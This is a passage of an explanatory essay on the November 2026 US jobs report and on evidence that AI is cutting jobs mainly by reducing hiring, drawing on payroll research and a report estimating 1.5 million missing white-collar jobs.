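The latest official employment figures, released on 4 December 2026, show that the US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force and no longer counted as unemployed.

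Economists disagreed about how to read the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, leaving few people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak". Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas said that job growth had become slow, with rising productivity making up for more of the difference. His description is the closest to what we would expect if AI were doing more of the work, but productivity can rise for many other reasons.

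One month of data cannot settle the question. A loss of 6,000 jobs is about 0.004% of the workforce, and the revisions to the two previous months were 13 times as large, so later revisions could easily turn the loss into a gain. AP's *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026) notes that the job market had been recovering from a weak 2025 before this report. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers' caution.

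AI alone does not explain which industries lost jobs either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, the largest fall Rainey lists, although cooks and hotel cleaners do little work that a language model can take over. Government employment fell by 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, partly because companies are investing heavily in AI. The total combines jobs that AI may have removed with jobs that it helped to create, and the figures do not separate them.

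### Jobs that employers never fill

Long described the United States as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. In such a market, employers can reduce their staff without dismissing anyone. Suppose an office has 20 junior clerks. Six leave each year for better jobs, and the office normally replaces all of them. After buying software that handles invoices, it hires only three, and a year later it has 17 clerks.

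The office has three fewer jobs because of AI, but it laid nobody off, so Challenger and the state have no layoffs to record. In a survey, the six clerks who left would truthfully say that they had moved to other jobs. The three people the office would otherwise have hired do not know that the jobs existed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that since 2022 the separation rate for young workers, which covers both resignations and dismissals, has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The employment gap between the two groups opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. A count of layoffs could therefore fall while displacement grew, so the 41% drop in announced cuts in 2026 does not show that AI's effect on jobs is shrinking.

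However, hiring has slowed for workers of all ages and levels of exposure. A general slowdown would hurt young people most even without AI, because they need a firm to hire them, while older workers who already have jobs can keep them. Exposed occupations may suffer more because they often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter the labour market at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds. This makes a general slowdown less convincing as the whole explanation.

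A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the report's researchers as writing that the workers who would have filled those jobs are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed in the broader economy.

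The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also be responsible. The estimate assumes that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. But the shortfall of 1.5 million is seven times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023, by Challenger's count. If AI caused even a sixth of the shortfall, it would have eliminated more jobs by reducing hiring than employers have attributed to it in announced layoffs.
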